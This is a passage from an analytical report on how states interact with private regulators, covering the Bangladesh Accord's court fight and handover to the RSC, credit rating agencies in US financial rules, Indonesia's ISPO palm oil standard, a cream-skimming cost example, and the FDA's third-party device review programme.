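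Unlike most private codes, the agreement let the unions enforce these duties. If they thought a brand had broken its promises, they could complain to the Accord's steering committee, then go to binding arbitration, and finally ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award. IndustriALL and UNI brought two cases in 2016 at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague and settled both, one of them for $2.3 million. The unions could therefore pressure the brands, which could in turn pressure the factories. The Accord needed only the Bangladeshi state's permission to operate in the country.

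By October 2018 the inspectors had found more than 122,000 safety violations and confirmed repairs for about 90% of them, according to FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*, an article by a Bangladeshi manufacturer. *The Bangladesh Accord continues to operate* (2019), by the labour groups Clean Clothes Campaign, International Labor Rights Forum, Maquila Solidarity Network and Worker Rights Consortium, puts the repair rate at more than 90%. The agreement between a factory owner and labour groups is notable, even though both figures probably come from the Accord's own records. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Excessive employer influence is weakening worker safety protections in Bangladesh's garment industry* credits the programme with making over 1,600 factories safer for more than two million workers.

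### Why the government and owners objected

The owners had several reasons to object. They had to make expensive repairs on the orders of a body in which they had no say, and a factory that failed to comply could lose all its customers among the more than 200 brands in the scheme. A revised agreement in 2018 also covered more than dangerous buildings. *Accord gets 281 day extension to work in Bangladesh*, a 2019 bdnews24.com report, says the agreement sought to ensure severance pay for workers whose factory closed or moved for safety reasons, and put more emphasis on the right to join a union. The owners' main body, the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), wanted a national organisation to take over.

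Not every owner was hostile. The manufacturer writing for FashionUnited says the Accord brought scrutiny and enforceable repairs that the industry had never seen. He complains instead that foreign buyers still judge Bangladesh by Rana Plaza after a decade of improvement.

Bangladesh's government said its Remediation Coordination Cell, set up in 2017, could supervise the factory repairs. The government's case was reasonable in principle, since the Accord's founders had given the Accord a fixed term and expected the state to take over. Unions and labour groups replied that the state's inspectors were not ready. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about timing and partly about whether a state that had failed to prevent the Rana Plaza collapse could now force powerful owners to spend money.

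### The court orders

Smart Jeans, a Chittagong company that felt the Accord had wronged it, brought the legal challenge. In April 2018 the High Court responded by barring the government from extending the Accord's term beyond 31 May. Mirdha (2018), in *Accord's extension runs into trouble*, reports that the government granted six more months anyway on 10 May, and that the court prolonged its order a few days later. So at this stage the government was more willing than the court to let the inspectors stay.

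The court later told the Accord to stop work after 30 November, which would have closed its Dhaka office (Safi, 2018, *Bangladesh set to eject Accord following court issued restraining order*). Days after the deadline, the High Court temporarily lifted the order and scheduled another hearing (Preuss, 2018, *Bangladesh*).

The Accord then negotiated with the owners and signed a memorandum of understanding with BGMEA on 8 May 2019. On 19 May the Supreme Court accepted the deal and gave the Accord 281 working days to wind up its Bangladeshi operation. During that time BGMEA would have its own unit inside the Accord and take part in inspections, according to The Independent (Bangladesh) (2019).

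The two sides soon disagreed about what they had signed. The Accord said its functions would continue as before. According to labour groups quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2019), BGMEA took the agreement to mean that the Accord could not cut off any factory without BGMEA's approval. That reading would have given the owners' association a veto over the penalty its members feared most.

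### The handover and the unions' threat to leave

The new body was the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, or RSC. Under the terms in Bangladesh Accord and BGMEA's *Joint Statement Accord* (2020), the RSC would take over the Accord's local staff, offices, protocols and repair plans, continue to publish inspection results, and appoint a chief safety officer with the same independence as before. It would also support the government's own regulatory work. The big change was that brands, unions and factory owners would have equal numbers of seats on the board. The RSC took over on 1 June 2020.

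Worker Rights Consortium's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* says the brands and unions agreed to this while the government was threatening to shut the programme down. It adds that leaders of BGMEA and its knitwear counterpart appointed the owners' representatives. The negotiated council therefore gave the owners a share in running the inspections, which the court orders alone could not.

A year later the unions also refused to cooperate, after the brands proposed to monitor their own compliance without an independent secretariat to report on them. In IndustriALL's *Global unions to withdraw from unenforceable garment factory safety scheme in Bangladesh*, UNI's general secretary said that unions could not be a "rubber stamp" for a partnership between brands and the industry.

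The unions and retailers' representatives announced a new agreement, the International Accord, on 25 August 2021. It kept the brands' duties legally enforceable, committed them to support the RSC and allowed for programmes in other countries. It took effect on 1 September with 77 brands, according to IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord*. The timing suggests that the threat to leave helped, which is plausible because factory owners and brands could run inspections without unions but needed the unions' signature for a binding agreement with them.

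### The position in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Clean Clothes Campaign, Worker Rights Consortium and Maquila Solidarity Network reported that factory owners were weakening the RSC. Their research found that owners' influence had undermined the process for enforcing repairs and delayed a programme to prevent boiler explosions. Some factories cut off for failing to make repairs were still exporting, in some cases to brands that had signed the Accord. The groups blamed the owners rather than the RSC's staff and called for a governance structure that would keep owners out of the inspection process.

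The International Accord's secretariat still monitors whether brands keep their promises, and in Bangladesh the brands can keep them only through the RSC. But Clean Clothes Campaign's *Memo on the RMG Sustainability Council* points out that the RSC is not accountable to the secretariat.

The three groups are witness signatories to the Accord and have campaigned for its model for years, so they are not neutral. They also count brands and factory owners as one bloc when they say corporate interests hold two-thirds of the board, although the two often want different things. In November 2025, for example, the RSC was about to let workers use its complaints system for wages, overtime and other labour rights as well as safety, and the owners objected (Singsit, 2025, *BGMEA concerned over Bangladesh RSC's labour rights expansion*). If owners controlled the council outright, the plan would probably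 not have got that far. The findings about enforcement are more specific and harder to dismiss, because a factory that can keep exporting after the programme cuts it off has little reason to pay for repairs.

Repair rates are inconclusive. TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* reports that on 31 August 2026 the Bangladeshi programme covered 1,759 factories and 2.8 million workers. Inspectors had made almost 294,000 safety findings, and hundreds of factories still had outstanding hazards. Average progress on repairs was 81%, down from 90% in 2018, but the number of findings had more than doubled and the two percentages may measure different things.

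Meanwhile the agreement has grown. The International Accord (2026) announced in September that 300 brands had signed, its highest number yet. It has also had a programme in Pakistan since 2023. The part of the agreement that covers Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026, and TexTalks reports that the parties are preparing to negotiate its renewal.

### When refusal ends a private regulator

The courts and the government could close the Accord's office because they controlled its right to work in Bangladesh, but they could not make foreign brands trust the state's inspectors or control the contract between the brands and the unions. Expelling the Accord outright might also have led brands to move orders to other countries, a serious risk for one of the world's largest clothing exporters. Both sides had something to lose without a deal, and the factory owners insisted on seats on the board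 as a condition of making one.

Refusal is more likely to end a private regulator when only the incumbent can supply something essential and the regulator's customers cannot go elsewhere or retaliate. The federal police were in that position with passports. Refusal might have ended the Accord if its customers had been small local shops that could not easily move their orders abroad. When powerful customers still want the service, refusal is more likely to lead to a bargain over who runs it.

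However, demand from customers alone does not protect a private regulator's power to punish. In 2021 the brands proposed to monitor themselves, which suggests that at least some would have accepted a weaker scheme, and the unions had to hold out for a binding one. A private regulator can therefore survive a hostile government and still lose its power to punish, unless someone with a reason to defend that power also has bargaining leverage.

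The Bangladeshi state gained less from the handover than the factory owners did. Inspection passed to a private council, where the regulated firms hold a third of the seats, rather than to government inspectors. Weak state enforcement, which had made the Accord necessary, also persisted. In May 2026, IANS's *Labour reforms in Bangladesh's garment industry remain on papers* described a new labour law but warned that the country still lacked a strong record of enforcing such laws. Until that changes, the government will struggle to persuade brands and unions that its inspectors can do the job alone.

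## What happens when the state adopts or copies a private regulator?

The courts in Bangladesh ordered a private regulator to leave, but a state can instead co-opt one by writing its judgements into official rules, as American financial regulators did with the credit rating agencies. A state can also imitate a private regulator by setting up an official version, as Indonesia did with a private scheme that certifies palm oil.

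### The steps of co-option

Co-option can go through four steps: recognition, reliance, conditions, and supervision or absorption. Each step changes who controls whom. Suppose a food ministry decides to use the private auditor who checks a dairy's hygiene.

When a ministry formally recognizes a private auditor as competent, the auditor gains customers and the ministry gains modest leverage over it. Tusikov notes that a private regulator can lose credibility if the state weakens or withdraws its recognition.

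The ministry begins to rely on a private auditor when it gives the auditor's certificate a legal effect, for example by exempting certified dairies from the spring inspection. The auditor then decides who gets a legal benefit, so dairies will pay for a certificate even if no supermarket cares about it. The auditor also gains some power over the ministry, because the ministry may cut its own inspectors and then struggle without the private ones.

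The ministry can regain some control by imposing conditions on the auditor, such as registration, published methods and limits on conflicts of interest. These conditions work only if the ministry is willing to strike the auditor off, and that threat is weak when nobody else can do the audits.

Under supervision, officials regularly examine the auditor's work and can punish it for bad audits. Absorption goes further and makes the auditor part of the state, or something close to it, as when Parliament gave statutory powers to the UK Takeover Panel, which regulates company takeovers. The state then has formal control but still depends on the auditor's staff for expertise.

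The order and pace of these steps can vary. American regulators relied on credit ratings for decades before setting formal conditions for the agencies that issued them.

### How ratings entered the rules

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, given as a letter grade from AAA downwards. John Moody began publishing bond ratings in 1909, and the early agencies sold their ratings to investors. Between 1968 and 1970, according to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on government archives, the agencies began charging the companies and governments whose bonds they rated. These issuers prefer high ratings.

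The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, turned to ratings after a wave of failures among broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers. It wanted a stricter rule on how much capital these firms must hold. Under such a rule, a firm must count its securities at less than their market price. The deduction, called a haircut, is larger for riskier securities.

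The SEC's 1972 draft did not mention ratings. Firms close to the New York Stock Exchange, whose own rules already used ratings, suggested including them. Of the 151 letters the SEC received in the first consultation, 13 mentioned rating agencies and nine recommended making their ratings compulsory. Some SEC staff disagreed. They knew that a division of Moody's had rated the Penn Central railway's short-term debt "prime" until three weeks before the company went bankrupt in 1970, and one official argued for using market prices instead.

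The final rule, published in June 1975, tied the smaller haircuts to ratings from at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". The SEC did not define the term, but in March 1976 it named Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch as qualifying agencies.

SEC (2014) sets out the deductions that later applied. A firm with $100 million of ordinary bonds deducted between $2 million and $9 million from its capital if two recognised agencies had rated them in one of their top four grades, and normally $15 million if not. The ratings therefore freed at least $6 million of capital, which made highly rated bonds more attractive to hold whether or not the ratings were right.

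The SEC had given the rating agencies power over a legal benefit but did not want to judge how they used that power. In 1976 some members of Congress proposed letting cities appeal bad ratings to the SEC, and a commissioner replied that the SEC did not wish to be involved. A year later SEC officials concluded internally that Moody's and S&P had not properly investigated New York City's finances before its 1975 crisis, but they did not propose reviewing either agency's status.

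### The regulatory licence

Frank Partnoy, a law professor then at the University of San Diego, has argued since 1999 that rules of this kind gave the agencies a "regulatory licence". In his 2009 testimony to the SEC, *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*, he compared it to a driver's licence, which permits the holder to take part in a regulated activity.

Partnoy argues that once the law attaches benefits to a high rating, issuers need one even if investors have stopped believing it. A rating agency can then become less accurate without losing its income. He was disputing the view that reputation keeps agencies honest because investors would stop reading an agency whose ratings misled them, and issuers would then stop paying it. Official recognition also protected the agencies from competition. The economist Lawrence White, in Senate testimony (White, 2009), called it a barrier to entry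 and noted that only three agencies had it at the end of 2000.

As early as 1995, Moody's executive Thomas McGuire warned that issuers were coming to pay for "a license from a government" rather than for credibility with investors. *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016), a brief from the US Treasury's research office, quotes his warning.

Soroushian also describes two relevant studies. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan studied DBRS, a rating agency that the SEC recognised in 2003. After that, securities rose in value if DBRS had rated them higher than other recognised agencies and its rating reduced regulatory requirements. Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace studied a 2002 decision to let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities backed by commercial mortgages. The prices of these securities rose relative to those of similar corporate bonds. Rating agencies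 also upgraded them much faster than comparable securities backed by home loans, whose rating-based requirements had not changed.

The DBRS study is good evidence that recognition itself has value, because the same agency's opinions became worth more when their legal effect changed. It does not show that ratings are uninformative. The agencies point out that borrowers with lower ratings default more often. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, answers that anyone could achieve that correlation by following market prices and the news. The historian Richard Sylla, by contrast, considers the 1975 rule a minor detail and credits the agencies' analysts with creating a lot of value.

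### The failures of 2007 and 2008

In the years before the crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them in layers of differing risk. Many of the loans were subprime, made to borrowers with weak credit. Some investors could buy only highly rated securities, so the banks needed the agencies' ratings. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, most subprime loans went into securities that at least one agency had rated investment grade, the range generally considered safe enough for cautious investors.

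In July 2007 the agencies began downgrading these securities on an unprecedented scale. Some fell quickly from a high grade to junk, and holders rushed to sell. Soroushian shows how the capital rules had spread the danger. A bank could hold less capital against a security if an AAA-rated insurer guaranteed it, and the insurer AIG had sold $379 billion of credit protection to institutions that wanted lower capital requirements rather than less risk. When the guaranteed securities collapsed, AIG's rating came under threat, and the government rescued the company before its rating could fall to junk.

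The inquiry commission later called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". The regulatory licence only partly explains their role. Research that Soroushian cites found that rating standards for mortgage securities declined between early 2005 and mid-2007, and a rule from 1975 cannot by itself explain the timing. Poor models and the fees issuers paid for a booming new product must also have mattered.

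### Supervision and the order to remove ratings

Before 2006, SEC staff recognised rating agencies through informal letters, as the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating* (2007) describes. A 2006 law required the SEC to publish its criteria and gave it power to register and oversee the agencies. These formal conditions came 31 years after the SEC first relied on the agencies' ratings, and only a year before the downgrades began.

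The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened supervision of credit rating agencies and tried to end regulators' reliance on their ratings. It created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC to examine the rating agencies. Section 939A required every federal agency to replace references to credit ratings in its regulations with its own standard of creditworthiness.

The SEC made the change for broker-dealers in 2014. A firm can now use the smaller haircut if it determines under its own written procedures that a bond carries only a "minimal amount of credit risk". The firm may still consider ratings, but the first decision now belongs to it and not to the rating agency, and it has an interest in calling its bonds safe. Under the old rule, every firm relied on the same ratings. One commenter warned that under the new one, two firms might apply haircuts of 9% and 15% to the same bond.

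### How far reliance fell

Federal rules came to rely much less on credit ratings. Soroushian found that regulators had rewritten most of the rules that used them by 2016. The SEC did not replace ratings in some of its rules on securities offerings until June 2023. Lizarraga (2023), one of its commissioners, supported that change.

Partnoy found many exceptions. Federal laws on loans for highways and water projects still required investment-grade ratings, and in 2016 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a new rule that used them. The order also did not apply to state law, which governs insurance.

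State insurance regulators still use credit ratings to decide how much capital insurers need. In *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), writing for the regulators' association, the NAIC, admit that an agency needs only SEC recognition to qualify, and that state regulators therefore rely on its ratings "with no oversight" of their own. The NAIC has designed a way to challenge individual ratings. If its analysts find a rating at least three notches away from their own assessment, a group of regulators votes on whether to set it aside. *Private Credit*, by the rating agency KBRA, reports that the NAIC approved this power in August 2024 but delayed its planned January 2026 start. Insurers and rating firms have resisted a separate plan to vet the agencies, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers, rating firms push back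 on NAIC credit rating oversight plan*.

The NAIC did give up ratings for mortgage securities, but it hired other private companies to assess them. The asset manager PIMCO began modelling home-loan securities for it in 2009. BlackRock took on commercial mortgages in 2010 and was doing both by 2015. Soroushian warns that such firms may do much the same work as rating agencies under lighter supervision.

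Private reliance on ratings grew. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2022), in *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management*, searched bond fund prospectuses for limits on what managers may buy. In the United States, the share of funds using ratings in these mandates rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020. In Europe it rose from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021. These figures show that removing ratings from rules did not make investors give them up. They do not measure compliance with section 939A, because mandates are contracts with investors.

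Partnoy attributes the continued use of ratings to "stickiness", the difficulty of abandoning a measure everyone is used to. Baghai and colleagues consider that possible, but also suggest that investors have no practical alternative, or that competition pushes fund managers to promise clear limits on risk. They find that younger funds are more likely to use ratings, which counts against simple inertia because a new fund has no old mandate to keep. New funds may still feel obliged to follow a market-wide convention, however.

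More supervision did not clearly improve the ratings either. CFA Institute's *Impact of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) summarises a study that found lower ratings, more false warnings and less informative downgrades after the law. These effects were strongest where Moody's and S&P had most reason to protect their reputations. This complicates Partnoy's claim that reputation no longer constrains the agencies, because concern for their reputations apparently made them more cautious, though not more accurate.

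### Did the state regain control?

On a favourable reading, the government mistakenly handed a public decision to private firms, then corrected this by registering and examining them and taking back most of the decision. On a critical reading, official adoption made the firms' income depend less on accuracy, which weakened them as a private check on borrowers, and later supervision did not fix this. Partnoy reports that the new office found many failures at the agencies, but that regulators imposed little discipline and the office's reports mostly did not name the agency at fault.

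The evidence from before 2008 fits the critical reading better, mainly because of the DBRS and commercial mortgage studies. For the years since, the best test would compare ratings that still bring a legal benefit with similar ratings that no longer do. Partnoy's remedy would gain support if accuracy improved mainly where the benefit disappeared, whereas equal improvement in both groups after examinations began would suggest that supervision contributed more. Partnoy warns that in other fields where governments may defer to private bodies, a private judgement is hard to remove once a rule depends on it. Those fields now include AI, where there are proposals to license private regulators.

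### Palm oil: a private standard and its official copy

When a state copies a private regulator, the private body remains outside the state but gains an official rival. Growers in Indonesia, the world's largest producer of palm oil, have cleared large areas of forest for plantations. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), which companies and the conservation group WWF founded in 2004, began certifying growers in 2008. In March 2011, Indonesia's Ministry of Agriculture launched its own standard, Indonesian Sustainable Palm Oil (ISPO). According to a joint study by the two schemes, the main difference is that RSPO is voluntary, while the government requires plantation companies and mills to comply with ISPO.

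RSPO's members, who include growers, manufacturers, retailers, banks and campaign groups, vote on its rules. The Indonesian government writes ISPO's rules, which now appear in a 2025 agriculture regulation, according to Mutu Certification's *ISPO Certification*. But both schemes use private certification firms as auditors, such as Control Union, which describes its role in *ISPO Indonesian Sustainable Palm Oil*. The company under audit normally pays the auditor. Indonesia therefore replaced the private rule-maker but kept private auditors, who have a conflict of interest similar to that of the rating agencies.

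The two standards also have different requirements. ISPO requires plantations to obey the existing rules of Indonesia's ministries and local governments, according to Eco-Business' *Indonesia could collaborate with RSPO, official study finds*. RSPO goes beyond national law and has, since 2018, prohibited new planting on peat and the clearing of forests that store a lot of carbon. A company with a valid permit to clear such a forest could therefore satisfy ISPO and fail RSPO. But ISPO will reach further along the supply chain, since it becomes compulsory for processing companies by 2027, according to VietnamPlus' *Indonesia strengthens palm oil industry through sustainability certification*.

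ISPO certificates cover more than a third of Indonesia's plantations, which total over 16 million hectares. RSPO has certified 4.9 million hectares worldwide, some of which also have a national certificate, according to Food Ingredients First's *ISPO leads global palm oil certification as EUDR compliance challenges remain*. ISPO's share is low for a compulsory scheme that began in 2011, though it would be high for a voluntary one. The government has also moved its deadline for small farmers. The palm oil company Musim Mas gives it as November 2025 in *Indonesian Sustainable Palm Oil (ISPO)*, but the Chinese-language newspaper Shangbao Indonesia (2026) reports that growers must now be certified from 19 March 2029. An industry figure in Palm Oil Magazine's *Stricter ISPO Enforcement Urged to Ensure Certified Palm Oil Supply Chain* (2025) says that uncertified fruit and oil still enter the supply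 chain, some of it passed off as certified.

### What certification achieved

The best-known study of RSPO's effect on forests is Kimberly Carlson and colleagues' *Effect of Oil Palm Sustainability Certification on Deforestation and Fire in Indonesia* (2018). It used satellite data from 2001 to 2015 to compare certified and uncertified plantations across about 188,000 square kilometres. Certification cut the yearly rate of forest loss by a third, from an estimated 9.8% to 6.6%. It had no measurable effect on fires or on the loss of forest on peat.

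The total benefit was small because most companies that sought certification had little forest left to clear. By 2015, certified areas held less than 1% of the forest remaining inside Indonesian oil palm plantations. Courtney Morgans and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference between certified and uncertified plantations in Indonesian Borneo on any of the environmental, social or economic measures they examined.

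Researchers have studied ISPO's effects far less. Carlson's result shows its potential advantage, since a compulsory standard can reach plantations that still have forest and whose owners would never volunteer. A looser standard that applies everywhere may save more forest than a strict one that applies where the trees are already gone, provided that it forbids some clearing that would otherwise happen and the state enforces it.

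### Democratic control or a weaker rival?

Supporters of ISPO can say that Indonesia's government, rather than an association with many foreign members, should decide how Indonesians use their land. In the opinion article *The twilight of RSPO*, Suhardi (2026) describes the change as a welcome move from a private monopoly to "sovereign regulation". Critics can say that the government has given growers a certificate that is easier to get and hopes buyers will accept it in place of the stricter RSPO certificate.

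That worry mainly concerns Europe. In December 2026 the Council of Palm Oil Producing Countries called for wider recognition of the Indonesian and Malaysian standards, especially in Europe, according to Antara News' *CPOPC pushes for European approval of Indonesian, Malaysian standards* (2026). The European Union's deforestation law requires importers to show that their palm oil does not come from recently cleared forest. EFI's *ISPO joint gap assessment* (2026) found that ISPO already collects some of the information importers need, including product quantities, suppliers and the legal status of the land. This makes ISPO useful to importers, though it is still less strict than RSPO.

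Some growers use both schemes. RSPO (2026) announced in June that 2,266 small farmers in Jambi province had obtained both certificates, ISPO for the domestic market and RSPO for exports. A ministry official said these farmers did not see the standards as competitors. The announcement is RSPO's own, and the farms cover only about 4,200 hectares, but it shows that the official standard need not drive out the private one. Palm Oil Magazine's *RSPO Launches New Sustainability Standard to Boost Inclusion* (2025) reports that RSPO has also made its requirements for independent small farmers simpler and cheaper to meet.

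Records of which companies hold which certificates would help settle the dispute. If companies drop RSPO once they have ISPO, and their foreign buyers keep buying, ISPO is displacing the stricter standard it copied. A claim of democratic control would be stronger if villagers near plantations could influence ISPO's rules and get a company's certificate withdrawn for breaking them.

Researchers could use satellite data to test whether ISPO protects forests. Because certification has spread slowly, they could compare forest loss on plantations before and after joining with loss on similar plantations that had not yet joined. They would need to analyze plantations that also hold RSPO certificates separately, to avoid attributing the private scheme's effects to ISPO.

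## Who is left with the hard cases?

Two institutions can handle the same case, as when an Indonesian palm oil grower holds certificates from two schemes, but usually a case goes to one or the other. How the cases are divided can make either institution look better than it is. Both can engage in cream-skimming, which means taking the easy or profitable cases and leaving the hard or costly ones to someone else. A newcomer can do this by accepting only simple work, and an incumbent can do it by giving up only the work it does not want.

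### A worked example

Suppose an agency reviews 100 applications a year. Seventy are easy and cost 1 each to review, and thirty are hard and cost 5 each. The total cost is 70 + 150 = 220, so the agency breaks even with a flat fee of 2.2. It makes a surplus of 1.2 on each easy application, which subsidises the hard ones, on which it loses 2.8 each.

A private reviewer with the same costs then opens, charges 1.5 and accepts only easy applications. All seventy easy applicants switch. The agency now earns 30 × 2.2 = 66 and spends 150, a shortfall of 84. It looks five times as costly as the newcomer because it spends 5 per case and the newcomer spends 1, but both would spend the same amount on the same kind of case.

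The switch has saved no work, since the two bodies together still spend 220. Of the 84 the agency lost, 49 went to the easy applicants, who each pay 0.7 less, and 35 went to the newcomer as profit. The agency can ask taxpayers for the missing money or raise its fee to 5, which more than doubles the price for hard applicants. Otherwise it has to spend less on each hard case.

If the agency instead keeps the easy applications and sends the hard ones to the private reviewer, with the fee still at 2.2, the agency makes a surplus of 84. The reviewer loses 84 and looks inefficient.

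| | Agency's income | Agency's costs | Agency's balance | Newcomer's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency reviews everything | 220 | 220 | 0 | n/a |
| Newcomer takes the easy cases at 1.5 | 66 | 150 | −84 | +35 |
| Agency keeps the easy cases and releases the hard ones at 2.2 | 154 | 70 | +84 | −84 |

An incumbent can impose the second kind of division if it controls who handles what. São Paulo's motor vehicle department, for instance, let Poupatempo handle only licences and vehicle registration. The work the department kept may have been difficult as well as profitable, so this example does not prove cream-skimming.

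### What a comparison can show

Davis's objection to treating a bypass as an experiment rests on the same arithmetic. Prado and Trebilcock list room for experimentation as an advantage of bypasses. Davis contrasts this with a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to a new arrangement or the old one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences to the arrangement. The groups must also stay separate. In a trial of a new policing method, criminals might flee to districts that still used the old one, and crime there would rise for reasons unrelated to the old method.

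A bypass has neither safeguard, because users choose where to go and both institutions serve the same population. Davis argues that good results at a bypass may be misleading because conditions may have improved anyway, the old institution may be handling the hard cases, or competition from it may be pushing the bypass's staff to perform well. He concludes that the only secure comparison is between the two institutions together and the old one alone at an earlier date. If a health system works better after opening emergency care units, it doesn't follow that the units should replace hospital emergency rooms.

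In the worked example, a government might close the agency because of its high cost per case. The newcomer would then have to review the hard applications too, and its average cost would rise from 1 to 2.2, which is what the agency used to spend per case.

Prado and Trebilcock agree with Davis about these limits. They had warned in their book that a bypass may perform less well once it becomes the dominant institution, and that it may later need a bypass of its own. They reply that randomised trials are often not an option for institutional reform. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo's trials with police in India, for example, tested only transfers of officers as an incentive, a far smaller change than Rio's pacifying units. Prado and Trebilcock also see some value in running two institutions side by side under the same conditions, and they rely on users' choices to show which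 is better.

They are probably right about policing, but users' choices do not solve the problem of selection. The seventy easy applicants prefer the newcomer because it doesn't charge them for other people's hard cases, and the thirty hard applicants have no choice. Paperwork review is also easier to test than policing, since two reviewers can assess the same file. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can often make this comparison because it repeats work that private reviewers have already done.

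### Private reviewers of medical devices

To sell a low- or moderate-risk medical device in the United States, a company often has to file a "510(k)" submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. In 1996 the FDA began a pilot that let companies take some of these submissions to private reviewers, and Congress wrote the programme into law the next year.

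The FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program and Third Party Emergency Use Authorization* (2024) explains how third-party review works. The manufacturer chooses an accredited reviewer and pays it directly. The reviewer examines the submission, asks the manufacturer to fix any deficiencies, and sends the FDA the file with a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to make the final decision. Companies can instead submit straight to the FDA. The programme does not fully bypass the agency, which accredits the reviewers and decides every case.

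The programme divides devices mainly by difficulty and risk. The law excludes class III devices, the highest-risk group. Private reviewers can handle permanent implants and devices that sustain or support life only if they give a detailed public health justification. The FDA may also exclude a type of device for any of these reasons:

- The technology is new or not well understood.
- The review needs complex clinical data or several kinds of expertise.
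- The reviewer would need confidential information that the FDA cannot share.
- Devices already on the market have shown safety problems.

The FDA removed duodenoscopes, flexible tubes that doctors pass into the small intestine, from the list of eligible devices because of safety problems with cleaning them for reuse. Most laboratory diagnostic tests remain eligible because they usually rely on simple clinical studies.

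Here the incumbent, the FDA, deliberately gives away easy cases to free its scientists for complex ones. It also gives up the fees, because a manufacturer that uses a private reviewer owes the FDA nothing for that submission. The ordinary fee depends on the size of the company but not on how hard the device is to review, much like the flat fee in the worked example. If the FDA repeats a private reviewer's work, it receives no fee for doing so.

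The rules also limit manufacturers' ability to shop for a favourable answer. A company cannot take a device to a private reviewer if the FDA has already turned it down, or if the company withdrew it after hearing the FDA's concerns. The FDA expects reviewers to report companies that consult several of them to find the one most likely to recommend clearance. The same concern arises when AI developers choose who evaluates their models.

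### Few submissions and no recommended rejections

The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) covers submissions from October 2022 to March 2026. The FDA's fiscal year starts in October, so the last column covers only six months, and 15 of its 43 submissions were still awaiting a decision.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions accepted | 77 | 68 | 67 | 43 |
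| Private recommendations to reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleared by the FDA | 64 | 60 | 51 | 28 |
| Rejected by the FDA | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| FDA requests for more information | 19 | 19 | 19 | 7 |
| Average days from the reviewer's receipt to the final decision | 158 | 149 | 141 | 106 |

The programme handled 67 submissions in 2025, about 2% of the roughly 3,000 510(k) submissions the FDA receives each year. Two of the nine private organisations in the report, Regulatory Technology Services and Third Party Review Group, took 65 of the 67.

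Private reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 submissions that had reached an outcome. There could be an innocent explanation for this, even though manufacturers pay the reviewers. Reviewers work with manufacturers to fix problems before sending the file, and hopeless applications may never get that far. The FDA rejected 9 of the 212 submissions it ruled on, about 4%. Manufacturers withdrew another 16, some of which may have been heading for rejection.

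The programme does not seem especially fast either. Submissions from 2025 took 141 days on average, although the devices are supposed to be relatively simple. FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, a draft agreement with the device industry, sets an average target of 128 days for all 510(k) submissions in 2028. FDA may not meet that target, since its *Performance Report to Congress* says it missed the equivalent one for 2024, but a route for simpler devices should still be comfortably faster than average. The 106-day figure for early 2026 will probably rise because the slowest cases are still open.

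### Why the FDA repeats the work

In a 2018 plan for the programme, the FDA admitted that re-reviewing submissions that private reviewers had already assessed had "been routine for many types of devices" and had kept the programme from fulfilling its purpose. The agency set a goal that at least 85% of submissions would need no substantive re-review by the end of fiscal 2021.

In its plan, the FDA blamed how devices were selected and the reviewers' lack of resources. Until 2017, the law fixed which devices were eligible, so some complex ones qualified and some simple ones did not. Private reviewers also lacked the FDA's confidential databases on earlier devices, its internal training and the help of experienced colleagues. The FDA proposed to remove complex devices from the list, offer better training and templates, and answer reviewers' questions during reviews.

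It also planned to check reviewers less as they proved reliable. FDA staff would check all of a new reviewer's early submissions, then accept a set number without a second review and audit one afterwards. Audits would become less frequent if the work remained good, and staff could resume full checks if it did not.

No official figure shows whether the FDA met its 85% goal. Its performance report counts requests for more information (0.25 to 0.31 per submission) but not re-reviews. Asking for a missing test result is a much smaller intervention than reviewing the whole file again, and FDA staff could also repeat a review without requesting anything.

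The problem persisted in late 2025. In the minutes of a November meeting with industry, FDA (2025) listed two challenges for the programme, its own routine re-review of private reviewers' work and too few submissions in any one product area for those reviewers to gain experience. These problems probably reinforce each other. A reviewer who seldom sees a type of device makes more mistakes and has less chance to earn the FDA's trust, so the FDA checks the work again. Manufacturers then gain little by using a private reviewer, so submissions stay low.

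The FDA's experience during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests one solution. When it received a flood of requests to authorise tests, it concentrated on new uses such as home testing and hired an outside organisation to review types of test it already understood. That organisation reviewed more than 100 requests, more than all the private 510(k) reviewers combined received in any full year since 2023. The FDA could send it many similar cases because the agency decided who reviewed each request, whereas in the ordinary programme each manufacturer chooses who reviews its device. The guidance does not report how good the outside reviews were, so the case does not show whether higher volume improves quality.

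A related programme that let private organisations inspect device factories was also little used. A 2007 report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FDA had accredited 17 of 23 applicants, but that accredited organisations had carried out only two inspections independently.

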